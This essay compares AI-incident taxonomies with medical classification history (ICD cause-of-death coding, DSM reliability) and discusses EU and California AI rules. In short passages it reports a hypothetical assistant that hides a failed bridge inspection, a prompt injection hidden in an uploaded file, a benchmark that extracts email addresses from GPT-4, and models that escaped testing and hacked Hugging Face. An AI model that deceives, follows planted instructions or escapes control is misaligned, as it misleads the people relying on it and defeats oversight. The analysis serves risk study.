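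Coders with doctoral-level expertise marked 48.68 percent of the labels in the first 41 incidents as known and the rest as potential. The published averages imply about 304 labels, of which 148 were known. About 49 of the 304 were labels for goals, which are nearly always known. If all the goals were known, then only 99 of the other 255 labels were, or 39 percent. The average incident also had 3.78 failure causes, so even a well-informed coder would often have had trouble choosing just one.

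Access to the company's records would help only partly. Paeth and colleagues note that a developer may not have kept adequate logs, and that customers may have modified the system or connected it to other systems. They also doubt that anyone can always establish what would have happened without the AI. Harm-based schemes also have this problem, because CSET's "direct link" depends on that judgement.

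Intent is especially hard to establish from outside. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) identified six routes to harm from more than 200 incidents, then tested them on a random sample of 200. She says outsiders often can't tell whether somebody made a harmful product by misusing an ordinary model or by building one for the purpose. When a case falls between deliberate design and an unforeseen side effect, she assumes the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. That rule is reasonable, but some cases will count as unintentional only because nobody had access to the company's internal discussions.

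The 2025 version of the MIT repository has a similar gap. Slattery and colleagues coded 20 percent of risks as "other" for the entity responsible, 31 percent for intent and 25 percent for timing. These figures don't show how often investigators would fail to find a cause, because the coders worked from published descriptions of risks, not from investigations of real events, and "other" includes risks that fitted more than one answer.

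### Whether coders agree

If harm is easier to code than cause, two people coding the same incident should agree more often about the harm than about the cause. Hoffmann and Frase found that their annotators were most consistent about death and disagreed more about intangible harm. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the game. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others might say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

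The usual way to measure agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that coders will sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 90 percent of incidents "unintentional" without reading them. They will agree on 82 percent of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, will be 0. If they read the incidents, still label 90 percent "unintentional", and agree on 91 percent of cases, kappa is only 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100.

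Neither Hoffmann and Frase nor Pittaras and McGregor report a kappa for their coding. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but didn't eliminate it, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience. The claim that coders agree more about harm than about cause therefore rests on annotators' experience, without a direct comparison.

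CSET could probably make part of that comparison. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, two annotators classify every incident independently before anyone reviews their work. If CSET has kept both sets of answers, it could calculate a kappa for each category of harm.

I expect death and injury to work well as categories. But many of the harms people associate with AI are intangible, and their causes can be easier to see than the harms themselves. People can easily tell that a politician's faked speech came from AI, but it is much harder to say whether it damaged an election. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar problem with reports that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud mostly to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer suffered harm, even if society did.

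### The 1927 compromise

Medicine began to classify diseases by cause before all the causes were known. In April 1927, a committee of the International Statistical Institute met in Paris to prepare the fourth revision of the list of causes of death. According to Moriyama and colleagues, the committee judged it premature to give more weight to etiology, or cause. It kept sorting diseases mainly by part of the body, but expected to move them to causal headings one at a time as knowledge grew.

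Members also proposed that coders classify a diagnosis made up of an adjective and a noun by the adjective, unless it was "alcoholic". In "tuberculous meningitis", for example, the noun describes an inflammation around the brain and the adjective gives its cause, so the death goes under tuberculosis. If the doctor writes only "meningitis", the death goes under diseases of the nervous system. The coder only has to read the certificate, and the cause takes priority when the doctor knew it.

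Diseases were already changing categories as doctors learned more about them. The 1920 revision moved cerebral atheroma, a narrowing of the brain's arteries, from the nervous diseases to the group containing hardening of the arteries. The 1929 revision moved gangrene from diseases of the skin, where it is visible, to diseases of the circulation.

An AI database could adopt the same rule. A leak of patient records would go under loss of privacy by default, but under attacks on AI systems if, according to the report, a hacker had tricked the system into revealing them. The privacy heading would then no longer contain every loss of privacy, just as the nervous diseases no longer contained every case of meningitis.

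The rule also depends on who supplies the adjective. A doctor has usually examined the patient before writing "tuberculous", but a journalist may write "rogue AI" after speaking only to an angry customer. The compromise would therefore work better with investigators' reports than with newspaper stories, the main source for the AI Incident Database.

### DSM-III and the price of agreement

American psychiatrists went further in 1980, when they largely removed causes from the definitions in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's list of diagnoses. The second edition, from 1968, had attributed "depressive neurosis" to an internal conflict or to an identifiable event such as a loss. Two psychiatrists could see the same unhappy patient and disagree about whether there was an internal conflict.

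In 1974, Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss reanalysed earlier studies of diagnostic agreement between psychiatrists and found an average kappa of 0.57 for schizophrenia and 0.26 for neurotic depression. Spitzer then led work on the third edition of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM-III), which defined most disorders by lists of symptoms. A major depressive episode required a low mood or a loss of interest, plus at least four of eight further symptoms, lasting two weeks or more. The manual still classified disorders by cause where doctors had established one, as with disorders due to brain damage.

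In the manual's field trials, the overall kappa for the main classes of adult disorder was 0.68 in the first phase and 0.72 in the second, and for schizophrenia it was 0.81. Stuart Kirk and Herb Kutchins argued in *The Selling of DSM* (1992) that these trials did not justify the claims made for them. For example, the clinicians had volunteered, and some pairs interviewed the patient together, so they heard the same answers.

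Later results support their caution. In the field trials for the fifth edition, published in 2013, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately. Kappa was 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depressive disorder and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. These figures show that a list of symptoms can't guarantee agreement, especially about conditions that overlap with ordinary experience. They don't prove that agreement had fallen since the 1970s, because the later trials were a harder test.

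The more serious complaint was that clinicians could agree on a diagnosis that wasn't valid. A diagnosis is valid if the patients who receive it have something important in common, such as a cause, a likely course or a response to treatment. Coders could similarly reach a kappa of nearly 1 by sorting AI incidents by the first letter of the company's name, but those categories wouldn't help anyone prevent incidents.

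The DSM-III definition of depression requires at least four of eight symptoms, which gives 163 possible combinations. Two patients could therefore have the same diagnosis with none of the eight symptoms in common. One might sleep badly, eat little, move slowly and feel exhausted, while the other might feel worthless, think about suicide, be unable to concentrate and take no pleasure in anything.

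In 2013 Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, compared diagnosis by symptoms to sorting patients by their type of chest pain, and said the institute would move its research away from DSM categories. Clinicians and insurers kept using the DSM because they still needed shared names for patients' conditions. A harm-based AI taxonomy could similarly serve regulators who need totals while frustrating engineers who want to know what to fix.

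### One harm, several causes

Medicine's experience with symptoms before Farr is weak evidence against classifying by symptoms, though it is often used as a warning against sorting risks by the harm observed. In 1775 the Scottish physician William Cullen published a classification of disease based largely on symptoms. It became standard in Britain's public services because it was simple and Cullen was a popular teacher, but Farr later found that he couldn't use it for statistics. The objections Moriyama and colleagues record are that knowledge of diseased organs had advanced beyond Cullen's arrangement and that most existing classifications were too detailed.

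Later statisticians also continued to classify some diseases by symptoms. In the international list of 1855, 27 of the 139 items were in a section for diseases that were ill-defined or described only by symptoms.

Boards of health in Italian cities used death certificates to follow plague epidemics without knowing what caused them. Officials could use the counts to locate the disease, but not to work out how to stop it. At one point, the authorities ordered the killing of all cats and dogs, which increased the number of rats, which carry the fleas that spread plague.

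AI has the same problem when one kind of harm has several causes. Hoffmann describes how antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", so that Google showed the pictures to anyone who searched for that phrase. She also describes an audit that found Amazon's search engine ranked products with false claims about vaccines above products that corrected them. Both cases belong under CSET's "detrimental content". But people were manipulating Google's search engine, while Amazon's was promoting popular and relevant products as it normally does, so blocking malicious users would have done little to fix Amazon's rankings.

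The remedies can even pull in opposite directions. Imagine that a county's AI assistant tells an engineer that a bridge passed its last inspection, when in fact it failed. A harm-based coder would record false information, or an injury if the bridge later gave way. There are at least three possible explanations:

| Why the answer was false | What happened | What the county should do |
|---|---|---|
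| Ignorance | The assistant had no access to the inspection report and guessed | Give it access to more records and train it to admit when it doesn't know |
| Manipulation by a user | A contractor uploaded a file with hidden instructions to report a pass | Stop uploaded files from giving instructions, close the contractor's account and check his other bridges |
| Deliberate deception | The assistant had read the report but hid the result, because training had rewarded it for closing cases quickly | Take it off the work, restrict its access, check its earlier answers and change the training |

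Giving the assistant more records would supply the information it lacks, but it would do nothing about the contractor and would give a deceptive system more to misreport.

The total could also fall while a danger grows. Suppose the county finds 60 false answers in a year, of which 45 come from ignorance, 12 from manipulation and 3 from deception. It gives the assistant access to more records, and the next year the figures are 15, 12 and 6. The total has fallen by 45 percent, from 60 to 33, so the county may well expand the system even though the number of deceptive answers has doubled.

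To tell the explanations apart, an investigator could repeat the question with the inspection report attached. If the assistant now answers correctly, it probably lacked the report before. If the answer changes only when the investigator removes the contractor's file, that file probably caused the error. If the assistant had the report, nobody had tampered with its files and it still said "passed", it may have misread the report or deceived the engineer. The investigator would then have to check whether its mistakes usually favour whatever its training rewarded. The county or the developer could run these tests if they had kept the files and logs, but a coder working from a newspaper story could not.

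## The case for sorting risks by who can act on them

When the county's AI assistant gave a false answer, the county could fix the problem, but a newspaper reader who learned the cause could not. People who sort risks by who can act on them think the categories should reflect this difference. A developer can retrain a model and a hospital can stop using one, but nobody can act on "misalignment" or "financial loss" in general. They argue that a category is worth having if a particular person or organisation can learn from it what to do.

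The people who can act on a harm are not always the ones who caused it. The developer of the hospital's dosing program chose the unrepresentative data and may need months to replace it, but the hospital can switch the program off tonight. The case would still go to the developer first under a scheme based on cause.

Health statisticians already sort some deaths this way. The OECD and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, keep a joint list of causes of death that are mostly avoidable in people under 75. The list classes lung cancer as preventable, mainly because fewer people could smoke, and appendicitis as treatable, because surgeons can cure it. It splits deaths from coronary heart disease equally between the two categories. A health minister can see from the totals whether to look at tobacco taxes or at hospitals. The list regroups ICD codes, so a death that nobody knows how to avoid still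 has a code. An AI taxonomy made up only of duties or tests would have nowhere to record a risk that no duty or test covers.

### Asking who was accountable

A taxonomy can cover every case without being useful. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of AI risks to whole societies, gives the example of sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month, which would put every harm in a category but teach nobody anything.

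"TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" sorts risks by accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were united, and whether they acted deliberately. These questions form a decision tree, modelled on the fault trees that safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a machine can fail. Someone classifying a risk starts with an AI technology that has harmed a society and stops at the first "no".

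| Question | If the answer is no | What Critch and Russell suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is a unified group, such as a company, army or social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Regulation like that for food and drugs, and an institution that watches how algorithms behave together worldwide |
| 2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Professional standards, and systems that predict and limit their own impact |
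| 3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Checking whether people benefit from a product, not just how much they use it |
| 4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference | Industry-wide rules, and outside audits of systems that people can interpret |
| 5. Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation (if yes, Type 6: state weaponisation) | Technical measures combined with policy |

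A risk's type shows where to start addressing it. Critch and Russell illustrate Type 1 with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. Fining one company would have done little, so the remedy has to come from a body that can watch all the programs together. If a single bank's program had caused the crash, an inspector could have started with that bank.

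Type 4 covers people who see a danger and go ahead anyway, the group David Krueger had in mind when he criticized the division of risks into accidents and misuse. Critch and Russell imagine a company whose automated testing finds that the company gains users by causing problems between them that only its own tools can solve. Some employees object, and one of them brings in an outside auditor. The auditor can't make sense of the system and finds no fault, so the company carries on. Better safety techniques alone would not help, because the company has no reason to use them.

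The tree leaves out harm to individuals, so it can't classify one child's overdose or the Uber crash. It also depends on what the creators of a technology intended, which may differ from what its users intend. If a hacker attacks a power grid with an ordinary commercial model, the tree's questions, taken literally, concern the company that made the model. The company meant no harm, so the attack falls under Type 3 or Type 4. Someone who regards the hacker's modified version as a new technology would instead classify the attack as Type 5. Type 3 or Type 4 would direct attention to the company's access controls, while Type 5 would direct it to the police.

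### Lists that trigger legal duties

Legislators can attach a duty to a category. The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose AI, and following a voluntary code is one way to meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would cover between 5 and 15 companies, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

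The chapter names four "specified systemic risks":

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing accidents with such materials
- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

A company has to assess all four risks for every model the chapter covers. It must write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached. If any of the four risks is unacceptable, the company has to hold the model back from launch, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

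The company also has to decide who inside it is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles to allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

The Commission now has some power to enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

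The dosing program falls outside the chapter because it was built for one purpose, and the chapter covers only general-purpose models. Discrimination, loss of privacy and environmental damage are not on the short list. Companies must consider them in a wider scan but can drop any they conclude are not systemic.

The wider Act is still changing. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes building a vocabulary of risks to match the Act while politicians were still negotiating it, which meant working through seven versions of the text. Further amendments took effect in July 2026. Anyone who copies categories from a law has to revise them when the law changes, even if the dangers stay the same.

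California's law combines a threshold of harm with a list of conduct. As enacted, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

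- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties for developers: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. The classification therefore leads mostly to decisions about disclosure. An analysis for the California Assembly calls SB-53's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

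A definition that requires both a listed type of conduct and a minimum level of harm from a single incident can exclude a great deal of harm. If AI agents set off another flash crash by trading lawfully, the losses could be many times $1 billion, but lawful trading is not on the list. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, no single incident would reach the threshold.

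Within a year, a real case tested the law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law did not cover the hack, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The models' behaviour seems to match the law's list, since they carried out a cyberattack and got away from their developer, but the hack presumably did not cause enough harm to qualify. The definition described the danger fairly well, but the harm threshold excluded an event that could have served as a warning. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

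California's attorney general sued OpenAI that November, using much older and broader legal ideas. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes accusations that the company made deceptive safety claims and developed models that could put the public at risk. General law can cover conduct that no list of AI risks mentions, but a company can't easily work out from the term "public nuisance" which tests to run before a launch.

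A named category also helps outsiders notice when a company has done nothing. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one for "loss of control", and said it might have broken SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group didn't need access to the model to see that a document was missing. But somebody does have to look, and *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

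### Categories that match tests

Auditors have to plan tests, which gives them a more practical reason to sort risks by action. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes a scheme from Eticas, a company that sells AI audits. The scheme has 10 categories and 70 subcategories, and Eticas intends each subcategory to need only one test procedure.

Their worked example is an early version of GPT-4 leaking personal data, as measured by a public benchmark called DecodingTrust. Testers put email addresses into the text the model was working from, then tried to make it reveal them. The model never revealed an address when it was shown no examples of such a leak, but it did so in 51 percent of trials after one example and in 84 percent after three.

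Eticas converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5, which gives 1, 4 and 5 here. The worst result sets the grade, so the model gets an E, the lowest. Averaging the three rates would have given 45 percent and hidden that the model's defences worked only against attackers who made little effort. A customer who reads this finding knows to keep personal data away from the model, and a developer can fix the model and run the same test again.

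The evidence for the scheme is still thin. Eticas has run the whole process, from test to grade, on selected subcategories in two categories, using benchmark data rather than a client's live system. Its business also requires it to keep most of its test methods private, so outsiders can't check them.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues state that copyright and patent disputes fall outside the scheme because an audit of a system can't measure them. They leave an empty slot for each way harm can occur that they have named but can't yet test for, such as one customer's data reaching another customer. They also acknowledge that the scheme grew out of their own audits and is not a neutral division of all AI risks. It reflects the fifty or so systems the company has assessed, so its categories are most detailed for the kinds of AI that clients bring most often.

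### Choosing the lighter category

When a category carries a duty, people have a reason to prefer a different one. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state's permit for testing autonomous vehicles. Permit holders had to report crashes and each time a human took over from the software. Uber argued that its cars were not legally autonomous because each had a person ready to take the wheel. California revoked the cars' registrations a week later, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no permit. Uber's fatal crash in 2018 happened there. A permit might not have prevented it, but California's rules would have made Uber report how often humans had to take over.

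New York City has had a similar problem with software that screens job applicants. A city law requires employers to publish an audit for bias if the software plays a large enough part in their decisions, but employers judge for themselves whether it does. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that had decided the law didn't apply to its software would also have published nothing.

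Researchers have measured this effect in medicine, though there the incentive was money. American hospitals receive lump sums for treating patients, and the amount depends on the group in which the hospital places each patient. Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner (2004), in *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership*, studied patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections. Between 1989 and 1996, the share placed in the best-paid group rose by 10 percentage points at non-profit hospitals and by 23 percentage points at for-profit ones. Better record-keeping could explain part of the rise, but not easily the gap between the two types of hospital. An epidemiologist who relied on the bills might have wrongly concluded that severe lung infections were becoming much more common.

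The EU's chapter leaves similar room for choice. Suppose a company's chatbot makes millions of lonely users dependent on it. The company could treat this as harmful manipulation, one of the four specified risks, and would then need measurable tiers. Or it could treat this as a risk to public mental health, which the chapter mentions only as an example for the wider scan, and then it may use other criteria if tiers are "not suitable". It could also argue that older, weaker chatbots have the same effect, so the risk isn't specific to advanced models and the chapter's duties don't apply. Under the chapter, companies should resolve such doubts in good faith, according to how likely and severe the harm is, but they make the first judgement themselves.

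Eticas's severity scale creates an incentive too. It treats a leak more strictly if the model memorised the data during training than if a user supplied them, because a user who supplied the data at least knew that the model had them. The worst severity begins at a 30 percent leak rate for memorised data and at 60 percent for supplied data. A company whose model leaks in 40 percent of trials would therefore prefer the auditor to conclude that users supplied the data. Under Critch and Russell's third question, a company can benefit from never studying the dangers of its product, because it can then truthfully say that it expected none, and its case counts as "worse than expected" instead of "wilful indifference".

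This is a reason to have somebody other than the companies assign the categories that carry duties, but not to give up those categories, because a category without consequences would have no effect on what companies do. Hospitals choose the codes on their own bills, but a statistics office usually codes the underlying cause of death, following international rules, and gains nothing by choosing one disease over another.

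Regulators can also make companies show their reasoning. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, such as what a company means by "safe" and when it stops testing. Companies would remain free to make their own choices, but the EU's AI Office could see and compare them. Such comparisons are difficult even for risks on the short list. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk.

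### Risks that nobody owns

Sorting risks by who can act works best when everyone already agrees on who that is. In the MIT repository, 68 percent of entries on disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale describe a human acting intentionally. Slattery and colleagues show that for risks from several AI systems interacting, no combination of entity and intent accounts for more than 32 percent of entries. These figures describe who causes a risk, which may not be who can prevent it. Still, a regulator looking for a party to hold to account would have an obvious candidate for the first group of risks but not for the second.

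Critch and Russell put Type 1 risks, which nobody is clearly responsible for, first in their decision tree. This makes the risks hard to overlook, but the institution they want to monitor algorithms worldwide did not exist when they proposed it. Until somebody creates one, the Type 1 label is mostly useful for telling legislators where action is needed.

A scheme based on tests has a different problem with new dangers, which stay off the public list until auditors have learned how to measure them. When Eticas added a category for AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, it kept the category internal until it had run pilot tests and matched the risks to other frameworks. Another 38 subcategories are still internal. The delay protects clients from half-finished tests.

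Defenders of short lists reply that a separate, open-ended search can find other risks. The EU's chapter requires companies to look beyond the four specified risks for others that could affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies must consider incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models, and their tests must allow for unexpected behaviour. California's definition has no comparable provision, and the Hugging Face hack suggests why it needs one.

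The reply is good if somebody has the time and the position to search. In the spring of 1981 Sandra Ford, a drug technician at the US Centers for Disease Control, noticed a run of requests for pentamidine, a treatment for a rare pneumonia. Doctors were ordering the drug for young men with no known reason to have weak immune systems. No single hospital had enough cases to see the pattern, but Ford could see it because the agency was almost the only American supplier. Her query, together with a report from doctors in Los Angeles, alerted the agency to the disease later named AIDS.

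Companies that search for risks in their own models are like those hospitals. They can find a fault in one model, but a danger that arises between several companies' models may look harmless to each company. The AI Office is better placed to see such a danger because it receives reports from all the signatories. But when the Commission published the code in July 2025, the chapter's drafters warned that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the Office, whose few experts were always working to urgent deadlines. They asked for a dedicated foresight unit. The Office has at least begun this work. In November 2026, Uuk reports, it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum.

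## Whether a case should have one category or several codes

A database could record causes, harms and responsible parties under separate codes, so that an engineer, a health agency and a court could each look up the code they need.

The main argument for giving each incident a single category is that the category totals then add up to the number of incidents. If coders can tick every category that fits, 100 incidents might produce 160 ticks, and a funder who divides a budget in proportion to the ticks will count some incidents more than once.

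People who prefer several codes object that a single category discards information that nobody can recover from the totals. The American surgeon and statistician John Shaw Billings raised this problem around the time of the first ICD revision in 1900. According to Moriyama and colleagues, he complained that statisticians had to force certificates with several causes of death into tables built for one. A death could therefore be harder to classify when the doctor wrote more on the certificate.

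### How medicine picks one cause of death

Raymond Pearl, an American biostatistician, gave the example of a woman who has an operation for breast cancer, develops pneumonia afterwards and dies. She would not have needed the operation without the cancer, would have lived longer without the operation, and might have recovered completely without the pneumonia. Pearl concluded that the cause of death depends on the point of view, or on the rules people have agreed on.

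The standard death certificate asks the doctor to set out the whole chain. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, describe the American version, which closely follows WHO's. Part I has four lines, joined by the words "due to, or as a consequence of". The doctor starts with the condition closest to death and works backwards. Part II is for conditions that contributed to the death but were not in the chain. If Pearl's patient also had diabetes, which slowed her recovery, her certificate might look like this:

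| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part I (a) | Pneumonia |
| (b), which led to (a) | Operation to remove the breast |
| (c), which led to (b) | Breast cancer |
| (d), which led to (c) | Blank |
| Part II | Type 2 diabetes |

The coder then applies the ICD's General Principle and takes the condition on the lowest line in use as the underlying cause, unless it is highly improbable that this condition led to everything above it. Breast cancer can lead to an operation, and an operation can lead to pneumonia, so breast cancer is the underlying cause. For a violent or accidental death, the underlying cause is the event that produced the injury, such as the fall that broke a hip.

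Next, the coder checks whether anything else on the certificate should change the answer. She might replace a general term with a more specific one from another line, or use a single ICD category that combines two of the conditions.

Many doctors fill in the form wrongly, and coders have rules for handling these errors too. Suppose the doctor writes the chain upside down, with breast cancer on line (a) and pneumonia on line (c). Pneumonia can't cause breast cancer, so the General Principle doesn't apply, and the coder chooses the condition the doctor wrote first, which is again breast cancer. Moriyama and colleagues explain that a doctor who misunderstood the form probably began with the condition uppermost in his mind. If the doctor puts only pneumonia in Part I and the cancer in Part II, the coder can still choose the cancer under another rule, which is to replace a condition that is obviously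 the direct result of something else on the certificate. ICD-10 applied that rule to pneumonia much more widely than ICD-9 had. In a sample of American certificates, the official underlying cause matched the first condition on the lowest line about 80 percent of the time.

These rules suit prevention. William Farr had argued that the primary cause matters most for preventing deaths because it leads to the others. Earlier rules sometimes served a different purpose. In 1900 Jacques Bertillon told coders who couldn't otherwise decide between two diseases to choose an infectious one, because public health officials wanted complete figures for infections. American officials kept adding to an index of decisions about which disease to record when a doctor listed two, and by 1914 it had thousands of entries.

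On the American death certificate of 1939, doctors were asked to underline the cause that statisticians should count, but a study in New York found that a large proportion ignored the instruction.

Shortly before the sixth revision, American statisticians coded one batch of death certificates by three methods. Coders agreed with one another more when they applied the old index to Part I than when they used the proposed international rules. The statisticians still adopted the international rules, accepting some loss of consistency for a more meaningful category. They could hardly ask doctors to fill in certificates more carefully while ignoring the doctors' opinions about what had started the chain of events leading to death.

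### What the other lines contain

The official statistics count Pearl's patient as one death from breast cancer and do not record her operation, pneumonia or diabetes. A surgeon looking for deaths after operations would not find hers, and neither would the head of a diabetes programme looking for deaths involving diabetes.

Counting deaths only by underlying cause leaves out most of those involving diabetes. In the United States in 1993, diabetes was the underlying cause of 64,751 deaths, but 202,322 death certificates mentioned it. A national survey of people who had died that year suggested that about 411,000 of them had diabetes. The official count therefore included about a third of the deaths in which a doctor thought diabetes had played a part, and 16 percent of the deaths among people who had the disease. Cancer was the underlying cause in 92 percent of the deaths for which doctors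 mentioned it. A minister who compares the two diseases by underlying cause will underrate diabetes, because it often contributes to deaths that have a different underlying cause.

Since 1968, American statisticians have coded the other conditions on death certificates as well. For each death, a computer file holds the underlying cause and up to 20 conditions from the certificate. When they ranked causes by the number of 1993 certificates that mentioned them, rather than by underlying cause, septicaemia, atherosclerosis and kidney disease entered the top ten, and HIV infection, suicide and chronic liver disease dropped out.

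In these fuller figures, someone who had cancer and died of a heart attack counts under both causes, so the totals no longer add up to the number of deaths. Uninformative entries also inflate the counts, because doctors often write "cardiac arrest" or "heart failure" to describe how someone died, whatever the disease. Heart disease was the underlying cause of 743,460 deaths in 1993, but 1,162,755 certificates mentioned some form of it. Without those two terms, the number of certificates falls to 877,570.

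The figures also depend on how much each doctor writes. If a doctor enters only "breast cancer", the certificate is sufficient for the official count but useless to a researcher studying pneumonia after surgery. Moriyama and colleagues therefore treat the additional conditions as a useful by-product of a form designed to find one cause.

### Adding axes

By 1948, medicine had begun to classify injuries on more than one axis. The sixth revision of the International Classification of Diseases let coders classify an injury by its nature, such as a broken thigh bone, or by its external cause, such as a fall. Death statistics used the external cause because safety officials want to prevent falls. A hospital needs to know the nature of the injury to treat it.

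The ninth revision extended this idea to diseases. People who ran medical care programmes pointed out that treatment depends more on the patient's condition than on the agent that caused it, while the ICD sorted mainly by cause. The compromise was a pair of codes, one marked with a dagger for the cause and one marked with an asterisk for the manifestation, meaning the form the disease took in the body.

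Tuberculous meningitis, for example, had long counted only as tuberculosis. With paired codes, a hospital could record it under tuberculosis with a dagger and under diseases of the nervous system with an asterisk. An official planning vaccinations could count the dagger codes, and a hospital deciding how many neurologists to hire could count the asterisk codes. Each death was still counted once, under the dagger code. ICD-10 kept the system and provided 82 categories for manifestations, which countries could use if they wished.

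Cancer specialists went further with their own adaptation of the ninth revision, which had separate codes for a tumour's site, tissue type and behaviour, such as whether it was benign or malignant. A single list covering every combination of 50 sites, 40 tissue types and 4 kinds of behaviour could need 8,000 entries (50 × 40 × 4), but three separate lists need only 94. Cancer centres could also convert their codes back into ordinary ICD codes, so their more detailed records could still be used in national statistics.

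After this success, WHO considered rebuilding the whole ICD in a similar way. At a conference in Sicily in 1979, some participants suggested other structures, possibly with three axes. The planners of ICD-10 then tried several two-axis designs, but Moriyama and colleagues report that these did not improve on the traditional arrangement. One reason may be that a tumour always has a site and a tissue type, even if nobody has examined it, whereas many diseases have no single site and others have no known cause.

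ICD-11 is more flexible. A coder begins with a stem code, which can stand alone, and attaches others only if they add information. *Postcoordination of codes in ICD-11* (Mabon, Steinum and Chute, 2022) describes a patient who trips over a loose rug at home and breaks a hip. One stem code records the type of hip fracture, and three extension codes add that it was on the right, transverse and closed. Another stem code records the fall, with extension codes for the rug and the home. The surgeon can use the first four codes, and someone running a campaign to prevent falls can use the other three.

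The codes draw on a shared base of entries called the Foundation, where an entry can belong under several headings. Pneumonia, for example, is listed as both a lung infection and an infectious disease. In the list that countries use for statistics, however, each entry belongs under only one heading. Pneumonia counts as a lung infection there, and the chapter on infectious diseases only cross-references it. This lets WHO keep several ways of finding a disease without counting it twice.

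### How often coders get combinations wrong

More codes mean more chances to make a mistake. If a coder gets each code right 95 percent of the time and her errors are independent, she will get all seven codes for the hip fracture right about 70 percent of the time (0.95 to the seventh power).

The best evidence comes from a national pilot of ICD-11 in China, reported in *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* (2024). Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave hospital coders two days of online training and then an exam with 25 cases to code. They analysed the answers of 58 coders, one from each hospital, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of coders.

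| Exam cases | Whole answer correct | Main stem code correct | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 that needed no combination | 91.4% | 93.7% | 0.85 |
| 18 that needed a combination | 79.1% | 91.6% | 0.76 |

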